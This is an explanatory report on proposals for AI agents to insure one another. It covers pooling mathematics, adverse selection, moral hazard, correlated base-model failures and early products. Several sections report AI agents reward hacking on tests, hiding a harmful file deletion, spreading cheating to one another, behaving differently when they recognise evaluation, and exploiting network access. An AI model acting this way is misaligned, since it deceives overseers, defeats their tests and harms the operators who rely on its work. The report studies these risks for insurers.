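# Moral hazard and correlated failure when AI agents insure one another

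## What it means for AI agents to insure one another

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions, such as sending payments, placing orders or changing code, with little human supervision. Agents sometimes make costly mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier, deleting a customer's files, or following an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an email. Since late 2025, a few researchers and start-ups have proposed that other AI agents should cover these losses for a fee, roughly as an insurance company does for a driver.

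People who design these schemes take most of their tools from ordinary insurance, and its old problems come with those tools.

### How insurance works

An insurance contract replaces a large uncertain loss with a small certain payment. The buyer pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay out if a defined loss occurs. The insurer can keep that promise because it pools premiums from many buyers, only a few of whom have a loss to claim for in any one period.

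An insurer bases its price on the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. A premium equal to the expected loss is called a fair premium. An insurer that charged only this would break even over many years, with nothing left to pay for salaries, claim checks or a return to the investors whose capital backs its policies, so real premiums are higher.

Pooling relies on the law of large numbers. If members' losses are independent, meaning that a loss to one doesn't make a loss to another more likely, the average loss per member tends to get closer to the expected loss as the membership grows. The insurer can therefore predict fairly well how many members will claim, though not which ones.

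If 1,000 AI agents insure one another and each has a 1% chance per quarter of causing a $10,000 loss, the fair premium is the expected loss of $100 per agent. Their pool collects $100,000 a quarter and pays ten claims on average, which total $100,000.

Ten is only the average. With independent losses, the probability of exactly *k* claims follows the binomial formula

P(*k*) = C(1000, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(1000 − *k*),

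where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of 1,000. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average, is √(1000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 claims. Eleven or more claims arrive in roughly 42% of quarters, and in each of those the premiums alone do not cover the bill. So a pool that holds nothing but fair premiums runs short almost as often as not. Very bad quarters are rare, though. In 99.5% of quarters the pool sees 19 claims or fewer, so $190,000 is enough for all but about one quarter in 200. Premiums bring in $100,000 of that, and somebody has to put up the other $90,000 in advance.

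The same calculation for other pool sizes shows what the members gain by joining together:

| Agents in the pool | Expected claims per quarter | Claims that cover 99.5% of quarters | Money needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | $400 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19 | $190 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 126 | about $126 |

An operator (the person or firm that deploys an agent) would have to set aside the full $10,000 to be this safe on its own. In a pool of 1,000 it needs to set aside $190, and no pool can reduce that amount below the expected loss of $100.

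### Where the sums break down

The table assumes that every agent carries the same known risk, that no agent behaves differently once insured, and that losses are independent. Insurance economists call the failures of these assumptions adverse selection, moral hazard and correlated risk, respectively.

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier members to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart. Suppose half of the 1,000 agents have a 0.5% chance of a loss and the other half 1.5%. The average is still 1%, so the insurer charges everyone $100. Operators of the safer agents pay $100 for cover worth $50, and eventually they leave. The remaining 500 pay $50,000 in premiums and can expect to claim $75,000. If the insurer raises the premium to $150, it breaks even again, but the safer operators still can't get cover at a price that fits their risk. If members' risks vary more gradually,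 each premium increase can drive out the safest of those who remain.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or more risks, because one is insured. For example, a firm might have a clerk approve each payment its agent makes, then let the clerk go once the policy is in force. If enough operators do the same and the chance of a loss rises from 1% to 2%, expected claims double to $200,000 while premiums stay the same. The operators need not be dishonest, since they may stop paying for care only because it now mostly benefits someone else.

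Both problems are familiar from human insurance, but Hu and Chen (2026) argue in *Insured Agents* that AI agents make them worse, because developers update models quickly, change prompts without the insurer seeing and swap the tools an agent can use. An insurer that inspects an agent in January may be covering what is in effect a different one by March.

Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause hits many policies in the same portfolio. It is doubtful that agents' losses are independent, because so many agents run on the same few large trained models, called base models. In an extreme version of the example, a faulty model update has a 1% chance per quarter of causing a loss to all 1,000 agents at once, and nothing else goes wrong. Each agent's chance of a loss is still 1%, so the fair premium is still $100 and expected claims are still $100,000 a quarter. But the pool owes nothing in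 99 quarters out of 100 and $10 million in the other. The $190,000 fund that looked ample would cover 1.9% of that bill, and adding members of the same kind would only increase it.

Something similar can happen inside a single firm. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that insures companies against agent failures, points out that an agent may repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026). A policy then has to specify whether that counts as one loss or thousands.

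### An insurer agent, a mutual pool and a chain

People use "agents insuring agents" for several arrangements, and they differ in who is left holding the loss.

In the simplest arrangement, an insurer agent backs another agent for a premium. In Hu and Chen's proposal, which works this way, the insurer agent locks up money as a stake on behalf of the agent that does the work, and forfeits it if a claim succeeds. The insurer agent picks its customers, sets their prices and keeps whatever is left after claims. Hu and Chen describe a design pattern rather than a finished system, and they analyze mathematically only a single transaction with one working agent, one insurer and one user. They leave the problem of a portfolio of agents that fail together for later research.

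In a mutual pool, the insured members own the fund and share its losses. Each of the 1,000 operators might pay $100 a quarter and promise up to $90 more in a bad one. No outside insurer takes a profit, and every member has a reason to care who else gets in. When losses are independent, the 19 members with losses draw on the 981 without. But the promise of extra money is weak in a common shock, because the operators who owe it have just lost $10,000 each. The report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a mutual for extreme risks, though its members would be the companies that develop the most advanced models, not the agents themselves.

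The remaining arrangement is a chain, in which insurer agents insure one another. Insurance that an insurer buys is called reinsurance, and it lets a small insurer write policies larger than its own capital supports. In a layered version sketched by Hu and Chen, one specialist insurer checks how well an agent resists manipulation, another checks the limits on its spending, and a "master insurer" above them relies on both certificates when it posts the final bond. Whether a chain reduces anyone's risk depends on the last insurer in it. If that insurer covers agents on the same base model as the first insurer does, one bad update exposes both insurers to losses.

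### Whose money it is

In all of these arrangements, "the agent pays" is shorthand for its operator paying. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, that agents "are not legal persons in any jurisdiction" and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. An agent may control a wallet, but the money in it belongs to an operator.

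If a bookkeeping firm's agent sends $10,000 of a client's money to the wrong account and there is no insurance, the client is out $10,000 and can pursue the firm. With a policy from an insurer agent, the client is paid from the insurer agent's stake, and the loss falls on whoever funded that stake, either another firm or a group of investors. If the stake is too small or already spent on other claims, any unpaid loss goes back to the bookkeeping firm, or stays with the client if the firm can't pay. If one company runs both agents, the policy only moves money within that company and transfers no risk.

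Contracts also shift losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that AI vendors cap their own liability, which leaves the remaining risk with the businesses that deploy the AI and, after them, with consumers. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft specification for contracts between agents, observes that existing technical specifications let agents prove who they are, delegate authority, keep records and move money, but none makes a party financially responsible for work it did not deliver.

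Ownership also affects how a premium influences behaviour. The operator chooses the model, what the agent can access and whether a human approves large payments, so a higher premium gives the operator a reason to be careful. It gives the agent a reason only if the agent's training or instructions make it take costs into account. Hu and Chen's model assumes the agent does this, treating it as a rational player who weighs the gain from cheating against its stake and its future business. That describes an operator reasonably well, but it is at best an approximation for a language model that has made a mistake such as misreading an invoice.

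### What exists between agents

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a live market in which AI agents insure other agents against their own mistakes. There are only a few designs, some hackathon projects and one small pilot.

The pilot comes closest to AI agents insuring one another. It involves three crypto firms: bond.credit, whose agent assesses risk; Zyfai, whose agent looks for yield on deposits; and Cork, which runs a market for trading protection. Cork's *Risk is the missing layer of agentic finance* reports that bond.credit's agent priced cover, Zyfai's agent bought it, and the trade settled on a public blockchain without human approval. The trade was real, with one agent taking on risk for a premium, but this account comes from the sellers, who staged the event to show their product.

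According to the project description, bond.credit's *Agentic Risk Coverage*, the team built the system over a hackathon weekend. Real money changed hands, but the first version sets prices by a rule of thumb, a "transparent heuristic", and the only recorded payout was part of the demonstration. The firm says it has placed $100,000 with agents and has indications of interest for about $5 million more, much of it conditional on the cover working.

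The pilot also covers a different kind of loss. The buyer's agent holds a crypto asset, and if the asset loses value, the agent may exchange it for other assets at a fixed rate. The contract pays nothing if the agent makes a mistake, such as sending the asset to the wrong address. It resembles a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell at a set price. The pilot shows that two agents can agree a price and settle a contract for protection. It offers no evidence on whether an agent can judge another agent's reliability, or on how cover affects the insured agent's care, because that agent does not control whether the asset loses value.

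No chain of insurer agents is operating either. Cork's *Risk & capital formation in the age of agentic finance* describes "reinsurance-style secondary risk transfer" as the top layer of what the company hopes agents will build on its market.

Two other projects use the word insurance more loosely. Pact Network sells refunds on the small payments that agents make for data and computing. The agent adds a tiny premium to each paid request, and most of it goes into a fund for that service. If the service fails or answers too slowly, the fund returns the price of the request plus the premium, without the agent having to file a claim. This is true pooling, and the loss is easy to verify, which probably explains why the builders could automate it. But no AI underwriter judges the risk, the failure is the seller's and not the insured agent's, and the builders have shown it on a test network with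 a failure that they forced. VouchAI, another hackathon prototype, bills itself as the first agent-to-agent insurance protocol. A hiring agent and a working agent each lock up a deposit, and an AI model decides who gets what if they have a dispute. This is a deposit scheme with an arbitrator, because there is no premium and no third party carries the loss.

PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reports that the US comparison sites The Zebra and Insurify have opened their marketplaces to personal AI agents shopping for ordinary insurance. In these purchases, the agent assists the buyer, a human is the insured, and a conventional company carries the risk.

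### What human insurers do about agent losses

For now, an operator that wants cover for its agent's mistakes has to get it from human insurers. Much of the cover it already has may be accidental. Trout and colleagues find that most agent risk sits in "silent coverage", meaning older policies for cyber attacks, professional mistakes or general liability that neither mention AI nor exclude it. The insurers collected no premium for that risk and often cannot see it. Trout and colleagues also cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only suggestive. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which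 sells cover for agents and so gains if buyers distrust their existing policies.

Some insurers are closing the gap by excluding AI from their policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. An insurer may still choose not to use an approved exclusion at renewal. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), which draws on interviews with executives and analysts, found that cyber insurers were largely clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it. The exclusions are spreading in general business liability, while cyber insurers see AI as part of the risk they already cover.

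Some losses caused by AI agents are hard to cover under cyber insurance, even when the insurer is willing, because most cyber policies presuppose a security event such as a break-in. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair weaknesses. The agent instead exploits one of them, moves through the systems and exposes private data. The company suffers a loss, but there is no outside attacker, and the agent had permission to be in the network.

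Some insurance products are designed for this kind of case. AIUC launched in July 2025 with a safety standard for agents, audits against it and liability cover (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell began selling a separate policy to small and medium-sized US firms. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy covers the firm's own losses as well as claims by others. Its triggers don't require a hacker, and include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. This policy is the closest product on sale to insurance for the $10,000 mistakes in the running example, though the insurer is a company rather than an agent.

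It is hard to tell from outside how much these products would pay in practice. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and marked each pairing as covered, silent, excluded or not addressed. They worked from public material, often marketing pages, and warn that their count of covered threats is an upper bound because the actual contracts may cover less. CSIS puts the ceiling for specialist AI cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be more than enough for a pool of 1,000 agents with losses of $10,000 each, but AI companies already face lawsuits that run into billions.

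Card companies may end up absorbing some of the smaller losses. In *The next generation of commerce* (2026), American Express promises to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered with the company and has passed on proof of what the customer wanted to buy. American Express announced this protection in April 2026 as something it will provide "in the future".

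Insurers give several reasons for holding back. They have few past claims to price from, and one failure at a base-model provider could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. CSIS regards a third problem as the most basic: insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what the models do, or whether the promised safeguards exist. An insurer agent might have an advantage with this third problem, because software can read logs continuously, whereas a human underwriter sends a questionnaire once a year. Under Hu and Chen's design, the insured agent opens its private logs to the insurer in exchange for cover. No one has yet shown this working on a live portfolio. It would also help more with adverse selection and moral hazard than with correlated losses. An insurer that reads the logs could count how many of its members run on the same model, but this would not make their losses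 more independent.

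## Choosing members and setting premiums

If an insurer knew each agent's chance of failing, it could charge each operator a fair price and there would be no adverse selection. But operators know things that insurers don't, such as how often the agent failed in testing and what they plan to use it for. An insurer can try to find these things out, or it can design contracts that don't depend on knowing them.

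### How a single price loses the safe members

Suppose half the agents in a pool have a 1% chance per quarter of causing a $10,000 loss, and the other half have a 3% chance. Their expected losses are $100 and $300. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone the average, $200.

Whether the safe operators accept this depends on how much they dislike risk. Suppose each operator has $20,000 and values money logarithmically, a common way to model caution in which losing half of one's money is equally bad at any level of wealth. A safe operator would pay at most $138 for full cover, and a risky one at most $412. At a premium of $200, the safe half leaves. Those who remain claim $300 each on average, so the premium rises to $300, which they are willing to pay. The safe operators go without cover, although an insurer that could identify them could charge them between $100 and $138 and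 leave both sides better off.

The economist George Akerlof described this process in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer an average price, and owners of good cars withdraw them from sale. When risks vary gradually, members leave in steps. Suppose operators' expected losses are spread evenly from $100 to $300, and each will pay up to 20% more than its own expected loss. At a premium of $200, everyone with an expected loss below $167 leaves, and the average expected loss of the rest is $233. Raising the premium to $233 moves the cut-off to $194 and the average to $247. The process stops at a premium of about $257, with 43% of the operators still in the pool. If operators would pay nothing above their expected loss, it would continue until only the riskiest remained.

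In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found the same spiral in a simulated portfolio of agents. Under a flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The low-risk customers left, and the price rose towards the cost of insuring the financial firms.

### Sorting members with a menu

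Akerlof's insurer can change only its price. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, let insurers vary the amount of cover as well. In the example, an insurer could offer full cover for $300, or partial cover at the safe operators' rate of one cent per dollar of cover. Partial cover appeals less to a risky operator because it is three times as likely as a safe one to have to pay the uninsured part of a loss. If the partial policy is small enough, risky operators choose full cover, and each operator's choice reveals its type.

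How small is small enough? If the partial policy covers a share *q* of the loss, it costs $100*q*, and a risky operator is indifferent between the two policies when

0.97 × ln(20,000 − 100*q*) + 0.03 × ln(10,000 + 9,900*q*) = ln(19,700).

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.26. A safe operator can therefore insure about $2,640 of its $10,000 loss, for about $26. The insurer breaks even on both policies and nobody leaves, but the safe operators still bear most of their own risk. (The part they bear is a retention, which also gives them a reason to be careful.)

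Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that a competitive market may have no stable set of contracts. Suppose only 5% of the agents are risky. Full cover at a single price would then cost each operator $110, and safe operators would prefer that to a quarter of the cover for $26. A rival can therefore disrupt the existing set of contracts by selling everyone the same policy. But a second rival can then offer slightly less cover at a slightly lower price, which attracts only the safe operators and leaves the first rival with a loss. With these numbers, there is no equilibrium whenever fewer than about 11% of the operators are risky. Human insurers revise their products slowly, which may hide the problem. Insurer agents that can rewrite their offers every few seconds might repeat this cycle very quickly.

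The menu also works only if each insurer knows about every policy a customer holds, as Rothschild and Stiglitz assume. Otherwise, a risky operator can buy the partial policy from four insurers and be fully covered for about $106 instead of $300. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later let buyers and insurers choose what to disclose, and found that an equilibrium always exists in which everyone buys the same policy at the average price, in the amount that suits the safe buyers, and the risky ones secretly buy extra cover at their own higher rate. But if half the operators are risky, the average rate is two cents per dollar, and a safe operator in the example wants no cover at that rate, so it again goes uninsured. A shared register of policies would restore the menu, provided that operators couldn't buy under a second name.

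The 1976 model also assumes that buyers differ only in how likely they are to have a loss, a restriction that Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) criticize. Operators differ in other ways, such as wealth. A rich firm with a badly built agent may choose a small policy because it can afford the loss, and an insurer that reads this choice as a sign of safety will undercharge it.

### What an insurer can measure

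Since menus sort members only roughly, an insurer has good reason to look at the agents directly.

| Rating factor | What it tells the insurer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | How often similar agents fail or cheat in tests | The provider can change the model |
| Permissions | Which harmful actions are possible | The operator can widen them later |
| Task | The likely kind of loss | General-purpose agents take on new tasks |
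| Assets within reach | How large a loss could be | The amount may change daily |
| Action logs | What the agent actually does | The insurer needs access to private data |

Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, whether it deals with customers, and how open-ended its work is. They also mention a "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three permissions: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making significant internal changes. An agent with all three could read a fraudster's hidden instruction, find the customer list and send it out. An insurer can check whether an agent follows the rule from a configuration file, without understanding how the model works.

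An insurer can calculate the premium by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability per unit of use and by the amount of use. It then adjusts the result for the system's features, the business sector and accumulation risk, and divides by one minus the profit margin. Attacks by hired testers help estimate the worst loss, tests under normal conditions give a failure rate, and the volume of calls to the model measures use. Insurers have to rely on test results because there is little claims history.

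The discounts need to be large to keep safe operators from leaving. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports. In the example, 25% off the $200 premium leaves the safe operators paying $150, still more than the $138 they would accept. A 40% discount lowers their premium to $120, so they stay, and the risky half pays $280.

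Claims records won't identify the safe half quickly enough. If an agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a quarter without a loss raises the odds that it is safe by only about 2%. The insurer would need 108 loss-free quarters, or 27 years, to be 90% sure. Insurers therefore need evidence that arrives more often than losses do, either from tests or from the agent's daily work.

### How far the base model separates risks

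Such evidence can come from tests for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by taking a shortcut that satisfies an automatic check without doing the job properly. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, which includes cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating tests used 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, which is the kind of loss that could easily lead to an insurance claim.

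The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Base model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
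| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, whereas the gap that split the pool in the example was only threefold. Knowing the base model would therefore help an insurer set premiums, but it would need the exact version, because the rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. At the top of the table, the differences are too small to reflect in premiums. The two OpenAI models differ by only three runs in a thousand.

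An agent's cheating rate also doesn't measure the losses it will cause, since many shortcuts cost nobody anything and an honest agent can still pay the wrong supplier. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved worse in other ways, which gives some reason to expect a link between cheating and losses. But nobody has yet compared cheating scores with insurance claims, so an insurer could use the scores to rank agents but not to conclude that one should pay 80 times the premium of another.

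Another set of tests produced a much narrower spread. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking exercises for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% to 14.1%, over 475 runs per model. Part of the difference comes from the choice of models, since AISI tested none from the developers at the bottom of Gray Swan's ranking. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relation between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, so an insurer can't use ordinary benchmark scores in place of cheating tests. Measured rates also depend on the detection method. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that its own cheating figures reflect what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

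When premiums depend on an agent's base model, a discount for the most reliable model encourages operators to switch to it. This lowers the average failure rate but leaves more of the pool exposed to a single faulty update.

### Pricing from action logs

Xu and colleagues argue that the model is the wrong unit to insure, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank's payment system. They insure an "episode" instead: one customer, one task and one trace, meaning the log of what the agent did. The agent must also have a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions. The expected insured loss is

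*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)].

Here *p* is the probability of a claim, *v* measures how clearly the log ties the loss to the agent, *ρ* is the share the user keeps, *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible, *C* is the policy limit and E is the average over possible loss sizes. If a risky agent from the example has a $1,000 deductible, an $8,000 limit, a 10% user share and a log that leaves no doubt about the cause, the expected insured loss is 0.03 × 1 × 0.9 × $8,000, or $216, compared with $300 for full cover.

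The method estimates *p* from the log. Fixed rules score each action for irreversibility and multiply that score by a mix of other factors, such as how much the action affects. Reading a file scores zero for irreversibility, sending an email 0.8, a completed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1. The score for the whole trace gives extra weight to the worst actions, so that many harmless steps don't dilute the effect of one dangerous step.

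In one worked example, a coding agent repairs a program and then updates a live customer database. Its estimated chance of failure is 4.7% while it only reads files and 5.9% after it edits the program. At the ninth of ten steps, it changes the database without a trial run, and the estimate rises to 22.6%. The final estimate is 22.1%, so with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium, which includes a charge for extreme losses, is $12,324, or 42% of the amount at stake. Few operators would pay that much to insure one task, so a premium this high is effectively a signal to stop and have someone check the work.

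Xu and colleagues tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated episodes. On average, a flat price for each AI product missed the correct price by $17,700, and the price based on logs missed it by $569. The "correct" price came from the researchers' own simulator. For each episode, the simulator drew a failure probability, used it to generate the features of the log, added some noise, and multiplied the same probability by an average loss to get the correct price. The pricing method then had to recover a number already built into the logs. The test shows that the method works if logs are informative, but it doesn't show whether real logs are.

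Evidence from real logs is weaker. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the method's risk score was higher for a failed task than for a successful one about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network reached about 68%, but its scores would be harder to explain to a customer who disputed a premium. Both figures are also for predicting failed tasks, many of which would never lead to a claim.

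Xu and colleagues also had experts audit 300 traces. The second expert accepted 295 of the labels unchanged, but the review sheet already showed suggested answers, which probably raised agreement. The reviewers fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss estimate in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say their results can help compare pricing policies but should not be used as actual rates.

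They also derive a formula for the value of the extra information, which holds regardless of the simulation. If *Y* is the loss, *X* the product's identity, and *Z* adds the customer and the log, then better information reduces the average squared pricing error by

E[Var(E[*Y* | *Z*] | *X*)],

which is the variance of expected losses among customers who would otherwise pay the same price. In the two-type example, learning each agent's type reduces the squared error by 100², or 10,000. The total variance of a member's losses is 1,960,000, so the agent's type explains about 0.5% of it. Even an insurer with perfect classes has almost no idea who will claim next quarter. That half a percent still decides whether the safe operators stay.

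A second result is that the number of past episodes an insurer needs rises in proportion to the number of features in the log and falls with the square of the information's value. A narrow role keeps the number of features manageable. Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer has no comparable history to use in setting a premium for an agent that might do anything.

### When the class no longer fits the agent

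All of this assumes that an agent stays in the class the insurer gave it. The provider may update the base model without the operator noticing, and then even an honest operator can't report the change. Xu and colleagues propose a clause stating whether cover continues under a new version, with a fresh assessment after a major upgrade. Trout and colleagues propose that model providers and cloud companies tell insurers directly which version a customer is running. Insurers would then learn of the update, if the providers agreed to share the data. But the new version would have no track record, so the insurer would have to rerun its tests each time.

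Operators can also change an agent's instructions in minutes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Warnings against cheating cut the average rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. An insurer could require notice of every change and store a digital fingerprint of the approved text to detect changes. But because similar wording can have opposite effects on different models, the insurer would have to retest the agent to learn whether a change made it cheat more or less.

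An agent's risk class can change even when nobody has modified the agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating also carried over to new problems. An insurer that tests an agent alone may therefore greatly underestimate its risk in a team and set the premium too low.

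An operator can also escape a bad record by registering the agent under a new name. In the two-type example, a newcomer pays $200 because it could be either type. After one loss, it is three times as likely to be risky as safe, and its fair premium rises to $250. Under a new name, it pays $200 again. If new identities are free, no operator has to pay more than the newcomer's price, so the insurer must charge all newcomers more, including honest ones.

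Xu and colleagues' contract deals with a small version of this problem, in which a user halts the agent just before a dangerous step and restarts it to avoid a higher charge. The contract bills that user at the risk level recorded when the alert went off, but the insurer has to know that it is the same user. The insurer could attach the record to the operator's legal identity instead of the agent's account, and require a deposit to join. Operators could still set up new companies, though, and a deposit high enough to deter them may also keep out small firms with good agents.

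Agents that recognize tests are harder to deal with. If an agent fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 3% of the time in normal work, an insurer that relies on the test result charges $100 for a risk that costs $300. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. The same model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. That low rate may well be genuine, but an insurer can't tell from the test score. It could hide checks among real jobs, or compare an agent's results in tests with its results in live work. Asking the agent is not enough. 茄子 reports that AISI's researchers missed some cheating both when they questioned the models and when they read the models' written reasoning.

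### Keeping the safe members in

When a marketplace can't measure each agent's risk, it could require every agent to join the pool. The safe operators in the example would then pay $200 for cover worth $100, and they could avoid subsidizing the riskier ones only by leaving the marketplace. Large American employers take a milder approach to health insurance. They limit the number of plans and adjust contributions for risk, as Azevedo and Gottlieb note.

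A mutual offers a voluntary way to sort members by risk. In *Adverse Selection, Aggregate Uncertainty, and the Role for Mutual Insurance Contracts*, Smith and Stutzer (1990) added to the Rothschild–Stiglitz model a risk that affects all buyers together, which the insurer can't remove by adding customers. In their equilibrium, some buyers choose a fixed policy, and others choose a participating policy, whose cost or benefits depend on how the whole group fares. Mutuals sell the participating kind, and in the model the safer buyers choose it. Bearing some of the group's risk hurts a buyer less if it seldom has a loss of its own, so choosing a participating policy signals low risk, much as accepting partial cover does. A pool for agents could offer both policies and treat each agent's choice as some evidence of its risk.

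*Participating insurance contracts and the Rothschild-Stiglitz equilibrium puzzle* (Picard, 2009) shows that participating policies also solve the problem of the missing equilibrium. If a rival lures away a mutual's safe members, those left behind pay more, so the risky members want to follow and the rival's offer stops being profitable. Doherty and Schlesinger find that participating contracts do better than fixed ones when uncertainty about losses is correlated across buyers, as it is for agents that share a new base model. If everyone thinks the agents' failure rate is 1% and it turns out to be 2%, an insurer with fixed premiums has undercharged them all, but a mutual can collect another $100 from each.

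These are theoretical results, and they assume that buyers know their own risk. An operator that has just installed an agent may know no more about its failure rate than the insurer does, and then the insurer learns little from the operator's choice of policy. A mutual can spread a common shock only among its members, while an insurer with shareholders can pass some of it to investors. An operator that plans to disappear when the extra bill arrives will find the participating policy cheap, so the mutual may attract the members it wants to avoid unless it collects the money for that bill when they join.

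## Keeping insured agents careful

An operator can join a pool honestly, pay a fair premium and then become careless because it has cover. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, distinguish this problem, moral hazard, from adverse selection by its timing. The buyer knows no more than the insurer when they sign the contract, but later acts in ways the insurer can't observe.

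### Who might take less care

The operator makes most decisions about care, including which base model the agent runs on. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, treat the choice of model as a hidden action, along with the token budget, which limits how much text the model may process for a task. In their mathematical model, the party doing the work switches models when its share of the reward crosses a threshold. Small increases in a retention may likewise change nothing until one makes the better model worth its price.

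Even if an agent stays just as careful, an insured operator may also use it where more is at stake, as Xu and colleagues warn. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 firms, using a language model to make their decisions. AI adoption reached 84% when the firms could buy insurance and 75% when they couldn't. The simulation held moral hazard constant, so it can't show whether insured firms become careless, but wider use alone would bring more losses.

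Insurance can also make firms careless after a loss. A firm that has paid the wrong supplier may recover the money if it contacts the bank quickly, but it gains little by trying if it is fully insured. Economists call this ex post moral hazard. Parra and Winter's main example is patients spending more on medical care when an insurer pays.

The developer of the base model is usually not a party to the policy. Xu and colleagues argue that full cover can also lead the developer to invest less in safety, presumably because customers who always get their money back have less reason to demand a safer model. An insurer can restore some of that pressure by charging more for agents that run on failure-prone models.

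Even an agent that weighs costs can respond to insurance only if it knows about the policy. An invoice-processing agent whose instructions don't mention the policy will handle invoices the same way before and after its operator buys the insurance.

### How much of a loss the operator must keep

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance per quarter of causing a $10,000 loss, and its operator can cut this to 1% by spending $20 on care, such as having a clerk check unusual payments. The care is worthwhile because it prevents $100 of expected losses for $20. But an operator that bears a share *s* of each loss saves only $100*s*, so it pays for care only if *s* is at least 20%.

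A competent insurer expects this and sets its premium accordingly, so the cost of carelessness comes back to the operator:

| Contract | Premium | Expected loss kept | Care | Total | Total including risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0 | $100 | $20 | $120 | $158 |
| 20% retention | $80 | $20 | $20 | $120 | $121 |
| Full cover | $200 | $0 | $0 | $200 | $200 |

The last column adds the cost of the uncertainty itself for an operator that has $20,000 and values money logarithmically, as in the earlier examples. Full cover is worse than no insurance. A policy that leaves $2,000 of each loss with the operator preserves the care and removes nearly all of the risk.

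Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out how a contract should divide an uncertain result when one party's effort is hidden. For an insurer that is indifferent to risk, his rule is

1 / *U*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ × *f*ₐ(*x*, *a*) / *f*(*x*, *a*).

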